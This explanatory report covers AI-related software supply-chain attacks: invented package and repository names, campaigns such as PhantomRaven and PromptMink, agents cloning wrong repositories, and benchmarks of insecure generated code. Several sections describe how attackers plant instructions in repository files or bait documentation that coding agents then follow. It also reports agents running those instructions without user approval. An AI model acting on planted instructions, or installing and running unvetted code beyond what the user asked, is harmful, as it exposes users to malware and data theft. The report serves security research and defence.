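Registries count downloads by both people and automated systems. Mirrors copy new packages automatically, and security companies fetch them for inspection. Eriksen explains in *npx Confusion* that each new version of an npm package gets 60 to 100 downloads this way, so a package with ten versions could collect 1,000 downloads without a single user. Real use can also inflate the count, because a continuous integration server may download the same package for every build.

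Even when a real developer downloads one of these packages, a model may not have suggested the name. Eriksen's wider search led Aikido to register 128 unclaimed names that appeared in packages or their documentation. These were downloaded 121,539 times between July 2025 and January 2026, and three names accounted for 79% of the downloads. The most popular, `openapi-generator-cli`, with 48,356 downloads, is the name of a real package without its maker's prefix, `@openapitools/`. Another name came from the official documentation for the database library MikroORM, which had referred readers to a package that did not exist.

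Typing errors can also produce many downloads. Judis, a web developer, describes an npm package named with a single hyphen that had about 25,000 downloads a week, because people install it by accident when they put a stray space in the option `-g`. These cases set a high baseline for downloads of wrong names in general. Eriksen did not separate agents from people among the users of the 128 names, so models may have added to those downloads, but documentation and human shorthand are enough to explain them.

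### Evidence that would connect an attack to a model

To show that an attacker could have got a package name from a model, an investigator needs a record of a model producing that name in response to an ordinary request before anyone registered it. Testing a model afterwards is less reliable because a model with web search can find the attacker's package, and a newer model's training data may include the package or news about the attack.

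Such a record still does not prove that the attacker used a model, since the attacker could have come up with the same name another way. Confirming that someone was a victim requires further evidence, such as an agent's log showing that the model proposed the package and the installer then downloaded the attacker's code.

Lanyado saw `huggingface-cli` in models' answers before uploading the package, and `react-codeshift` was in the generated skill files three months before Eriksen claimed it. Churilov's April 2026 test also includes dated model answers. People later registered about 1% of the names in those answers, including one for an npm package that contained malware. The dates are good evidence that a model invented that name before the malware appeared, but they don't show how the registrant chose it or that anyone installed the package.

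A plausible package name is weak evidence by itself that a model invented it, because attackers used such names before coding assistants were common. *Beyond Typosquatting* (Neupane, Holmes and colleagues, 2023) catalogues the ways a package name can mislead a developer, of which misspelling is only one. More recently, Sonatype, a company that tracks malicious packages, found that most imitations of known projects use naming variants, such as an added word or a changed prefix, rather than misspellings. Any of these names could look like something a model made up.

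### PhantomRaven

In October 2025 Koi Security reported 126 malicious npm packages, the first from August, and named the campaign PhantomRaven. The packages looked harmless, but each listed a dependency by web address instead of by name, which made npm fetch another program from the attacker's server. This program ran during installation and collected email addresses and details of the computer and its build services. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Malware Uses Invisible Dependencies to Infect Dozens of Packages* reports 86,434 downloads in total. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) reports 83 more packages, bringing the total to more than 200.

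Koi Security called the campaign slopsquatting and said the attacker had registered names that assistants such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT suggest. One example was `unused-imports`, which resembles the real package `eslint-plugin-unused-imports`, an extension for the code checker ESLint. But Koi Security published no prompts or model output containing the names. It also said it had found victims who installed the packages on the advice of AI, but it did not name them or explain how it knew about the advice.

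A simpler explanation is that the names already appeared in ordinary code and documentation. ESLint has long let users leave out the prefix `eslint-plugin-` in their configuration files, so many correct files contain the bare name `unused-imports`. Babel, a tool that translates new JavaScript into older versions, has a similar convention, and many of the other names are those of Babel extensions without their prefix. Koi Security's list includes the comment that programmers write to make ESLint ignore the next line. Sonatype's additions include a placeholder from the instructions for an ESLint add-on, which users are meant to replace with the name of their own configuration.

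A model seems unlikely to recommend either of those as a package. They look more like the output of a script that collected words from configuration files and documentation, then kept the ones nobody had registered. Models learn from the same files and may suggest some of the same short names, so a developer could still have installed one on a model's advice, but the attacker did not need a model to find the names. Many of the remaining names imitate companies or their internal packages, and Sonatype described the campaign as "brandjacking" of organisations such as Adobe and Airbnb.

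In *The Return of PhantomRaven*, Misal and Raj (2026) of the security company Endor Labs identified 88 more packages that the same publisher had released in three waves between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the 259 lines in the program these packages fetched, 257 were unchanged. Misal and Raj also used the word slopsquatting, but they explained one large group of names as a bet that developers would forget to type the prefix `@graphql-codegen/`, which is a human mistake.

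Later in March 2026 the publisher contacted Endor Labs, denied any malicious intent, and said the aim was to show companies that they were vulnerable and to collect evidence for bug bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. Misal and Raj found that the program did not appear to have taken any passwords or keys, whereas Koi Security had described it as actively stealing credentials. They still objected that it gathered far more information than such research needs, was not labeled as research, and ran code that the publisher could change at any time.

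Paul McCarty of OpenSourceMalware, a project that catalogues malicious packages, said in a June 2026 podcast that the publisher was a bug-bounty researcher whose work McCarty had followed since at least 2024. According to McCarty, this person mainly uses dependency confusion, which fits the company names on the list much better than slopsquatting does. McCarty also said that such researchers were behind 25% to 41% of the entries added to a public list of malicious packages in late 2024. Counts of malicious packages can therefore overstate the amount of crime, just as download counts overstate the number of victims.

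The 86,434 downloads average 686 per package. A related package that Sonatype examined had three versions. If that was typical, scanners and mirrors would account for 180 to 300 downloads per package, or a quarter to just under half of the total. Real installations probably make up part of the rest, but nobody has shown how many followed a model's suggestion.

Aikido, Eriksen's employer, is more cautious about PhantomRaven than Koi Security is. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas writes for Aikido that the names are consistent with slopsquatting but that the company cannot prove the attackers' intent. In early February 2026, `unused-imports` still had 233 downloads a week. Durnas suggests these could come from AI recommendations, other packages that depend on it, or outdated documentation.

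### The npm flood of August 2026

In early August 2026 an attacker published more than 700 malicious npm packages within 48 hours. OpenSourceMalware tracked 788 packages, Socket's *Flooding Dropper* lists 789, and Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* counts 846 "software components". These packages were more clearly criminal than PhantomRaven's, because they downloaded malware that could steal data and give the attacker control of a Windows, macOS or Linux computer. The packages that OpenSourceMalware examined had no install script and ran their code when a program imported them, so blocking install scripts would not have stopped them.

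OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages* refers to slopsquatting in its title, but its text describes the names as apparently slopsquatted "or randomly generated". The difference matters because a model that had supplied the names might also suggest them to developers who asked it for help, whereas random names would reach those developers only by coincidence.

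Sonatype's analysis suggests that a script generated the names. The attacker combined terms such as "bigops" and "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later") with other words, and published a few packages from each of many automatically created accounts. Names taken from models' answers to ordinary programming questions should vary as much as the questions do, so many of them would be unlikely to share two unusual terms. A model could have helped to write the list, but that would not make the names likely to appear in other people's answers. Neither Sonatype nor OpenSourceMalware reports having tested whether any model suggests them.

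The attacker may instead have been imitating private packages at Russian financial companies. One of Sonatype's examples begins with the name of Dolyame, a Russian pay-later service, and the malware contains web addresses of a Russian bank and a payment company. OpenSourceMalware suspects a link to Moika, an npm campaign from the spring of 2026. SafeDep (2026) found that one account in that campaign published an imitation of a payment widget from the Russian bank Sberbank. Microsoft (2026) reported 33 malicious packages in May whose prefixes copied those of companies' internal packages. An attacker can learn such names from leaked configuration files or public code, or guess them from a company's naming habits.

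Investigators sometimes describe the same package name as both slopsquatting and typosquatting. In the June podcast, McCarty gave the malicious npm package `events-channel` as an example of a name that a model had hallucinated, but also called it a typosquat. McCarty said that several homemade servers for connecting models to tools depended on it, and the co-host, Jenn Gile, put its downloads at 168,000. In an August comment quoted by The Hacker News (2026), McCarty described it as a typosquat that used search-engine optimisation to imitate the popular `events` module. Both descriptions could be true, since a model may invent a name that resembles a real package's, but McCarty published no model output containing the name `events-channel`.

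### Packages promoted to models

An attacker can also choose a name and persuade models to recommend it. The security company ReversingLabs attributes one such campaign, which it calls PromptMink, to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) reports 60 packages and more than 300 versions over seven months, aimed mainly at cryptocurrency developers.

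The group put the bait and the malware in separate packages. The bait packages had some working cryptocurrency functions and documentation that praised how well they worked. They depended on other packages that stole passwords, keys and, in later versions, whole projects. When npm removed a malicious package, the group replaced it with another and updated the bait, which kept whatever reputation it had.

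Pezo argues that the documentation may have been meant mainly for coding agents looking for a package to fit their task. ReversingLabs found two adoptions that support this view. In January 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency and that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. On 28 February, a commit that listed Claude Opus as a co-author added the same package to a developer's automated cryptocurrency trading project.

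The Moltbook post is the better evidence that a model chose the package, if the agent described its own work accurately. The commit shows that Claude Opus helped add the package, but the developer may have asked for it by name. Pezo says the malware exposed the trading project's users to theft of their funds, but reports no actual theft. The attackers chose the package's name themselves, so neither case is slopsquatting.

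An attacker who promotes a package does not have to wait for a model to make a mistake and, as Pezo points out, can test the bait on models before publishing it. The same documentation may also attract agents that run on different companies' models, if they find packages through similar searches. Checking that a package exists does not protect against this, since the bait is a real package that does some of what the attacker advertises.

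### Confirmed victims

None of these investigations found a person or organisation confirmed to have been harmed by malware after a model led them to a package with an invented name. This finding does not cover code repositories, which agents also fetch under invented names.

Some victims may have gone unnoticed. A developer who discovers malware will usually delete it and change the stolen passwords, and may never find out why the package was in the project. The registry records the download but not the conversation that led to it. The cause is easier to establish when a coding agent installed the package, because many agents log the commands they run. Several security companies sell protection against slopsquatting, so they have a commercial reason to publish a confirmed case. None had done so by late 2026, which suggests that successful attacks were rare but does not prove that there were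 none.

Attackers who can hijack a popular package also have little reason to register an unknown one and wait for a model to send victims to it. According to OpenSourceMalware, takeovers of existing packages made up 60% to 65% of the records it added in the week of 11 May 2026. On 1 June, attackers compromised 32 Red Hat packages that together had about 80,000 downloads a week. `react-codeshift` had 12 downloads in the five days after its first day, despite appearing in 237 repositories.

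## Agents that fetch invented repositories

Coding agents also clone (copy) whole projects from GitHub, and models get the addresses of new projects wrong far more often than they invent package names. A GitHub address contains the owner's account name followed by the project's name. Developers tend to remember only the project's name, so they ask an agent to clone it and leave the agent to supply the owner. If the model invents an account, anyone can register it and add a project with the expected name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, published in July 2026, named these attacks HalluSquatting. They also work on agent skills.

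### Why new projects fare worst

The researchers asked six models for the command to clone ten projects that began in 2025 and were popular at the time of the study. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all without web search. Each model answered each question 100 times, and 92.4% of the 6,000 answers named the wrong owner. For five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, 0.9% of answers named the wrong owner. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest error rate on the new projects, at 72.3%, while both Gemini models were wrong every time.

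The researchers attribute the gap to training data, which probably doesn't include the owner of a project that started after the data was collected. The differences between models fit this explanation. Claude Opus 4.5 always named the right owner for two projects from January and February 2025, which both Gemini models always got wrong. If the researchers are right, a retrained model will still fail on projects newer than its data. But the old projects are also more popular than the new ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age. Each old project has more than 180,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, while the new ones have between 8,000 and 51,000. Models might also name the wrong owners for obscure projects from 2015.

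Ten projects is also a small sample, and repeating the question 100 times added little information because the model never gave the right owner in 53 of the 60 project-model pairs.

An attacker can exploit only some of these errors. About 27% of the answers contained an address that anyone could register, and this rate ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects. Many of the other wrong answers named a real account unrelated to the project. An outsider cannot register that address, but the user may receive unrelated code if the account has a project of the same name.

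### One wrong address from several models

Many of the errors were consistent within a model. In 26 of the 60 pairings, a single address accounted for more than half of the answers, and in 12 it accounted for at least 90%. Answers in other pairings varied much more, with up to 91 different addresses for one project.

The six models produced 1,616 distinct addresses, of which only 18 were both registrable and produced by two or more models. Li and Gao found similarly little overlap in 2025 among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and two versions of Llama 3.1. On average, the models shared 0.62% of their invented packages, 0.98% of their invented GitHub accounts and 0.70% of their invented domains. Li and Gao suggested that these errors are specific to each model.

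Like the 81% figure for packages, both counts leave out how often each name appeared. For two of the ten new projects, all six models gave the same registrable address, which made up about a third of all answers. Such a shared error is worse for a new project because many people want the project in the same few weeks, before any model has been trained on data showing who owns it.

### From a wrong address to an executed command

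Searching the web before cloning a repository nearly eliminated the error in most of the study's tests. How often a coding assistant searched depended on the application, the model and the wording of the request.

Google's Gemini CLI, a terminal coding agent, searched in about 15% of 500 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and issued a command to clone a registrable address in 26%. Cursor CLI, a similar tool, did much better with four Gemini and GPT models, which searched in 59% to 99% of runs and chose the wrong repository in 1.5% to 8%. It made no errors in 155 usable runs with Claude Opus 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched in only 31% of runs and had an average error rate of 71.5%.

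Small changes in a prompt's wording had large effects on how often models were wrong, and these effects differed between models. The researchers tried several phrasings in Cursor CLI on five projects. When they told Gemini 3 Flash to clone a project, it searched 99% of the time and was wrong 12% of the time. When they asked it to print the command for cloning the project, it searched 2% of the time and was wrong 98% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong 79% of the time with the first phrasing and 50% with the second. Searching did not always prevent errors. One project's name collided with another's, and Gemini 3 Flash got it wrong in 55% of runs even though it searched every time.

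The maker of an application can reduce these errors without changing the model. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI rarely searched and made errors in 65% to 75% of runs on one project. By April, when asked directly to clone the same project, it searched in 95% of runs and made errors in 5.6%. When asked to print the clone command, it still failed in 90% of runs.

For a complete test, the researchers registered the wrong address that models most often gave for an eleventh project and put a harmless copy of the project there. They counted how often each assistant fetched this copy, then altered the downloaded files on their own machine to see whether the assistant would follow instructions in them.

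| Assistant | Model | Fetched the wrong repository (of 20 runs) | Also carried out its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| Cursor | GPT-5.2 Codex | 7 | 4 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 | 6 |
| Gemini CLI, first test | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini CLI, second test | Gemini 2.5 | 10 | 7 |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 | 13 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 | 7 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 | 9 |

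In every test, between 20% and 65% of requests ended with the assistant acting on instructions from the wrong repository. These figures probably overstate the risk for an average new project. The wrong address for this project accounted for about 57% of the six models' answers, compared with about 35% for the most common registrable address for any of the other ten projects.

### The missing pause

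Cloning a repository copies its files but normally doesn't run them, so a person who clones the wrong project can still notice an unfamiliar owner or a page with no history before running anything. Agents often continued without pausing. Gemini CLI and Cline opened the project's documentation without being asked and acted on it in the same turn, and Cline's default settings let it run Python commands without approval. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat waited for another message from the user, but an ordinary question about how to run the project prompted them to act on the documentation too. No coding assistant refused because of what the files contained.

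This makes the choice of repository especially important, because an agent that has fetched the wrong project treats its files as the user's own work. However, the experiment did not compare the same requests with and without human approval, and a user who never knew the owner's name may approve a wrong one. It is therefore unknown how much protection is lost when agents fetch repositories without human approval.

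### Agent skills

Personal assistants made a related mistake when they installed agent skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace. The assistants had to turn a skill's displayed title into the identifier that ClawHub uses, and they often got it wrong, regardless of the skill's age. OpenClaw, an assistant that runs on the user's own computer, chose an unregistered identifier in 127 of 140 attempts with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two related assistants, ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, made the same errors.

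The researchers picked 14 skills whose titles were likely to cause trouble, so the 91% error rate does not apply to skills in general. Still, one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub. Four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4) tried to install it ten times each and failed every time, choosing the same unregistered identifier in 38 of the 40 attempts.

Models also recommend skills that nobody has written. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that different model families invented the same names, and that the 500 most common names made up 57% of the invented recommendations in one experiment. About 15% of the distinct names matched packages on PyPI or npm, so some may be real packages that the model mistook for skills. In an isolated test, the researchers published a harmless skill under an invented name and told Claude Code to install the skill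 it had recommended. Claude Code searched GitHub, found the new skill and installed it. Searching therefore protects the user only while nobody has claimed the name or the genuine project ranks higher.

A malicious skill file can also steer an agent towards a dependency of the attacker's choosing.

### How the vendors responded

The researchers reported their findings to the companies between February and May 2026, and most of those that replied did not consider the problem a security flaw. GitHub said that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour and that the risk lies with the agents. Cursor counted cloning an untrusted repository as an instruction to run untrusted material, which its bug bounty excludes. Anthropic closed the report because its programme excludes invented output and because the applications belonged to other companies. OpenAI and xAI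 also ruled the report out of scope, though xAI's safety team acknowledged a second submission.

OpenClaw said that a user who installs a skill has chosen to trust it, but that reasoning hardly applies to a user who asked for a different skill. NanoClaw's makers pointed out that it runs each agent in an isolated container, which would contain any damage. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess, and Cline said it would consider adding warnings. ClawHub was the most receptive. It agreed that misread identifiers are a supply-chain risk and was considering whether to reserve the riskiest ones, although it also said its scans would block malicious releases.

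Bug bounty rules determine what a company pays for, so a company that rejects a report may still change the behaviour it describes. But GitHub and Anthropic each attributed the problem to someone else's product, and several companies may continue to do so.

### Plugins, domains and content delivery links

Some outside components reach a program without an install command. A web page can load a JavaScript file from a content delivery network, a service that keeps copies of files on servers around the world. Some of these networks serve files directly from npm packages. If a model writes a link to an invented package and someone later registers the name, the network delivers that person's file to everyone who visits the page. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented npm packages in such links for each of the four models they tested.

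Models made errors much more often when naming plugins for GitHub Actions, the build service. Between 70% and 96% of the plugins they named could not be found, and 15% to 35% of the GitHub accounts listed as owners of the missing plugins were available to register. A plugin runs on the build server each time the build starts, so here too no developer approves an installation. However, a missing plugin makes the build fail, and someone will usually investigate. These rates are for small or old models, and there seems to be no comparable test of current ones.

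Models also supplied real but outdated components. Between 4.6% and 7.0% of the third-party web resources were versions with known vulnerabilities, and owners had marked 2.6% to 4.7% of the packages as deprecated. An attacker can exploit a published vulnerability in an old library without registering anything, and every project that received the same version has that vulnerability.

Only 1.7% to 3.4% of the web domains in Li and Gao's study were invented or expired, but attackers may already be using such domains. SC Media's *Attackers exploit AI-hallucinated web domains through ‘phantom squatting’* (2026) describes two cases found by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Attackers had registered domains that models also invented and that resembled those of a national postal service and a bank. Unit 42 regards this as a way to send users to fraudulent websites.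 As with package names, the match alone does not show that the attackers got the names from a model.

### Wrong names in documentation for agents

An agent can also install an unclaimed package by following a company's own documentation. Many websites now publish a file called llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024 to guide language models and agents to a site's important pages. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found that plugins had produced two thirds of the 584,107 files it examined.

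In August 2026, researchers at an Israeli startup reported that such files on 120 of the 6,214 domains they scanned, about 2%, referred to packages or domains that nobody had registered. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the work. The scanned domains belonged to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. The researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from large companies and startups.

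The test packages provide better evidence than the download counts for packages such as `huggingface-cli` because they recorded which programs had started the installation. The records showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved. These were real installations on company networks, although Schneier gives no separate count for agents and the packages did no damage.

TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists renamed or abandoned packages, copying errors and AI-written documentation as possible causes of the dead references. A model may have invented the name originally in some cases, as with `react-codeshift`, but the agent that installs the package is correctly following its source and does not need to invent anything, so training models to invent fewer names would not help. Agents from three companies ran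 the test packages, which shows that a shared document can produce the same error across different models.

It is less clear how many agents read these files. Ahrefs' *We Analyzed 137K Sites* found that 97% of llms.txt files received no visits in May 2026. Among the named AI tools, Claude Code fetched them second most often. Coding agents probably visit large technology companies' documentation more often than they visit an average website, so the 120 files may matter more than the 97% figure suggests.

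An attacker also appears to have claimed one of these names before the researchers did. 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, reports a malicious npm package connected with Clerk, a login software company whose llms.txt file was among those with an unclaimed name. A malicious package under a documented name is a more direct threat than the researchers' harmless ones, but its existence does not establish that any agent installed it. The article's figures for the experiment differ slightly, with 8,565 files instead of 8,265 and a first installation within four minutes.

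## Insecure patterns in generated code

Code that a model writes itself can contain security flaws, which checking package names and repository addresses does not address. Researchers have measured these flaws since 2021, mostly with tasks that have an obvious but insecure solution. By September 2026, the best coding agents produced working code for almost nine in ten such tasks, but in the most demanding tests less than half of that working code was secure.

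### The Copilot experiment

In June 2021, GitHub released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggests code while a developer types. Two months later, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, the first systematic test of its security. They wrote 89 scenarios, each a short, unfinished program in which a careless completion would introduce one particular flaw. Fifty-four scenarios, in Python or C, covered 18 of the weakness classes on that year's CWE list of the 25 most dangerous, with three scenarios for each class. Another 17 were variations on a single database task, and 18 involved hardware designs.

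The researchers asked Copilot for up to 25 suggestions per scenario, discarded duplicates and code that would not compile, and inserted the rest into the unfinished programs. They checked each program only for its scenario's flaw, using CodeQL where it had a suitable rule and reading the code themselves otherwise. About 41% of the 1,689 programs were vulnerable, as were 39% of Copilot's top suggestions, which a hurried developer is most likely to accept. Rates differed widely by flaw. Path traversal, which lets a visitor reach files outside the permitted folder, occurred in 60% of the relevant programs. Cross-site scripting, in which a site puts a visitor's text into a page where a browser may run it as code, occurred in 19%.

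The 41% figure measures how often Copilot wrote insecure code in situations where a simple working answer could be insecure. Pearce and colleagues chose these scenarios and describe them as artificial, so the figure is not the rate in daily use. Most code does not handle passwords, uploaded files or database commands. If one request in ten gives the model an opportunity to write a certain kind of flaw, and it does so 40% of the time, 4% of requests lead to that flaw. The study may also have underestimated the rate within its scenarios, because the researchers checked only for the intended flaw in each one and counted unfinished code as safe.

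Scanners flag far less AI-generated code in public repositories than in tests that target known weaknesses. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites an analysis by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 files that developers had attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories. Scanners detected at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python had the highest rates of any language. Surikov's own test used 26 Python prompts that each targeted one of nine weakness classes. The share of first drafts with no findings was 54% for Claude Opus 4.8, 47% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for Sonnet 5 and 31% for Haiku 4.5. Both sets of results are based on scanner matches, which can include false alarms.

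Even a low rate of flaws per request adds up over a whole application. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) examined applications whose makers had described what they wanted and left the coding to an agent. It found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of the deployed applications, and rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities critical or high in severity. If an application has 50 parts, and each independently has a 5% chance of containing a flaw, the chance that at least one part is flawed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Most generated code could therefore be sound even if 91% of applications contain a vulnerability.

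### Veracode's repeated test

Veracode, which sells code scanners, has given successive models the same kind of test since 2025. Its 80 tasks cover four flaws in four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and C#), with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are SQL injection, cross-site scripting, weak cryptography and log injection, in which a user's unfiltered text enters a program's log and can forge entries. Each task has a secure and an insecure solution, the prompt does not mention security, and Veracode's own scanner grades the result. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that in the first round, more than 100 models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases.

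The average pass rate then hardly moved for a year. It was about 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in July in its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October 2026 the average rose to 62%, but the best score was only one point higher than a year earlier, at 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol (Veracode, 2026) compared with 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025). Veracode (2026) nevertheless called 73% a record and gave the previous high as 68%.

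The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so stronger newcomers may account for part of the rise. Vonk also found that the scores for the four flaws do not average to the headline figure. In October they were 87.4% for cryptography, 83.7% for SQL injection, 18% for cross-site scripting and 12.6% for log injection, an average of 50.4%. The July scores average 49.3%, so by this measure the improvement was about one point, compared with six in the headline figure.

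This may be because the scores for each flaw include older models that the headline average leaves out. The July report has a similar discrepancy, with averages of 53% for large models and 51% for both medium and small ones, which cannot average to 56%. If older models are included, the nearly constant score for log injection would hide any recent progress on that flaw. Veracode has not explained the difference, so its figures are better evidence of which flaws are hard for models to avoid than of how fast the newest models are improving.

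### Tests of function and security together

An empty program passes every security test, so a model can get a high security pass rate with code that does not work. Veracode reports that nearly all the code in its test is syntactically correct, but syntactically correct code can still fail to do what was asked. Newer benchmarks run the code and check both whether it works and whether it is secure.

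*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features of real open-source Python projects. Programmers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability and later fixed it. The researchers removed the feature from the vulnerable version and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that did not mention security. Hidden tests then checked whether the feature worked and whether it still had the vulnerability. The tasks cover 79 weakness classes, and the reference solutions average 175 lines. Because every feature was insecure when people first wrote it, the scores don't show whether agents write less secure code than people in general.

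Endor Labs, a security company, uses SusVibes for a public leaderboard. The table combines the original result with one from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (April 2026) and five from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, September 2026).

| Agent and model | Works, % of tasks | Works and is secure, % | Works but is vulnerable, % | Secure share of working code, % |
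|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) | 57 | 11.8 | 45 | 21 |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9 | 24.0 | 61 | 28 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6 | 20.1 | 48 | 30 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3 | 19.6 | 41 | 32 |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7 | 32.4 | 41 | 44 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1 | 34.1 | 48 | 42 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2 | 37.4 | 50 | 43 |

From Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.1, the share of tasks with working code rose by 30 points, and the share with code that was both working and secure rose by 26. Despite this improvement, a developer who merges whatever passes the functional tests would have merged vulnerable code in 45% of tasks in 2025 and 50% in September 2026. The comparison may favor the newer models, because Endor Labs tells its agents to follow security best practices, and Zhao and colleagues did not do so in their main test.

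The secure share of working code rose from roughly 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.0 to 42% for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. Haynes calls this a step change, which it is relative to those two earlier models, but Opus 5 had already reached 44%. Between Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, Anthropic's models got better at completing the tasks, but their working code was no more likely to be secure.

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap between working and secure code. It uses 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts turned into Java applications. Each vulnerability has three tasks, which ask the agent to fill in a function, write whole files, or rebuild a large part of the project. The security tests attack the running program. Six models produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. Their code was both working and secure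 for 16.4% (Kimi K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) of tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol second at 24.7%. Rebuilding more of the project did not make the code less secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent filling a gap in existing code tends to follow the vulnerable design around it.

The six models' failures also overlapped heavily. All six failed on 252 of the 450 tasks, compared with about 107 expected if the models had succeeded independently at their measured rates. All six succeeded on 19 tasks, though almost none would be expected under independence. Some tasks are harder than others, and some of the failures were code that did not work at all. Still, the overlap suggests that switching to another company's model often leaves the same vulnerability in place. At least one model produced working, secure code for 198 tasks, and Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that models complement one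 another, since the best single model managed only 113.

Other tests also show a gap between working and secure code, but its size varies. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports a study of Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, funded by the security company Checkmarx. These models solved 83% to 95% of 200 tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw the task was meant to invite.

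*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) found only a small gap between working code and code that was also secure. Across 48 tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 produced working code in 94.2% of attempts and code that was both working and secure in 86.7%. The model is newer than those in the *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, but the tasks are also different, and nobody has published results for one model on both sets. Wu and colleagues chose to favour vulnerabilities whose fixes spread over many lines and files. This difference in tasks is a reason to treat all of these scores, like the original 41%, as measures of particular tasks. None of the joint results cited here cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

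### A flaw that functional tests miss

The invoice search described earlier might look up a customer's invoices in either of these ways:

```python
# Insecure: joins the visitor's text into the command
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = '" + name + "'")

# Secure: passes the visitor's text separately, as data
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM invoices WHERE customer = %s", (name,))
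```

For most names, both lines return the same invoices. In the first, a quotation mark in the visitor's text ends the name early and the database reads the rest as part of the command, so a visitor could see or change other customers' records. The second line is a parameterised query, in which `%s` marks the place for a value and the database treats whatever the visitor types as that value.

Current models usually choose the secure code in short tasks. In Veracode's tests, they did so in 84% of SQL injection tasks. The secure version is no longer than the insecure one, and a model can write it without looking at the rest of the program. But to prevent log injection, a model may have to trace user input through several functions.

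### Insecure examples in the training data

Public code contains many examples of both secure and insecure code, and a model that predicts likely code learns both. Pearce and colleagues suggest that, as a result, flaws common in open-source projects will also be common in Copilot's output. They also point out that security advice changes while old code stays online. Copilot often suggested hashing passwords with MD5, which programmers once considered secure, presumably because so much old code uses it.

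Researchers varied one database task and found that the surrounding code strongly affected whether Copilot's suggestions were secure. With the basic prompt, 6 of 25 suggestions allowed SQL injection. When the researchers added a separate, secure database function to the file, none of 18 suggestions did. When they made that function insecure, 17 of 18 did. Copilot could write both secure and insecure queries, and it followed the example already in the file. A project with one insecure query is therefore likely to get more of them.

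Changes to the comments had smaller effects. The model made 12 vulnerable suggestions out of 25 after a comment claiming that someone had already fixed an SQL injection flaw, and 10 after a request to work "in a secure manner", compared with 6 for the original prompt. With so few suggestions per prompt, chance could explain much of the difference.

Newer models can also memorize a specific vulnerable program. Wu and colleagues' security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of the six models and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. This probably happens more in benchmarks based on public projects than in new private code, which has no original to reproduce. It would still affect anyone who asks for a standard component that a well-known project once implemented insecurely.

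### Prompts that do not mention security

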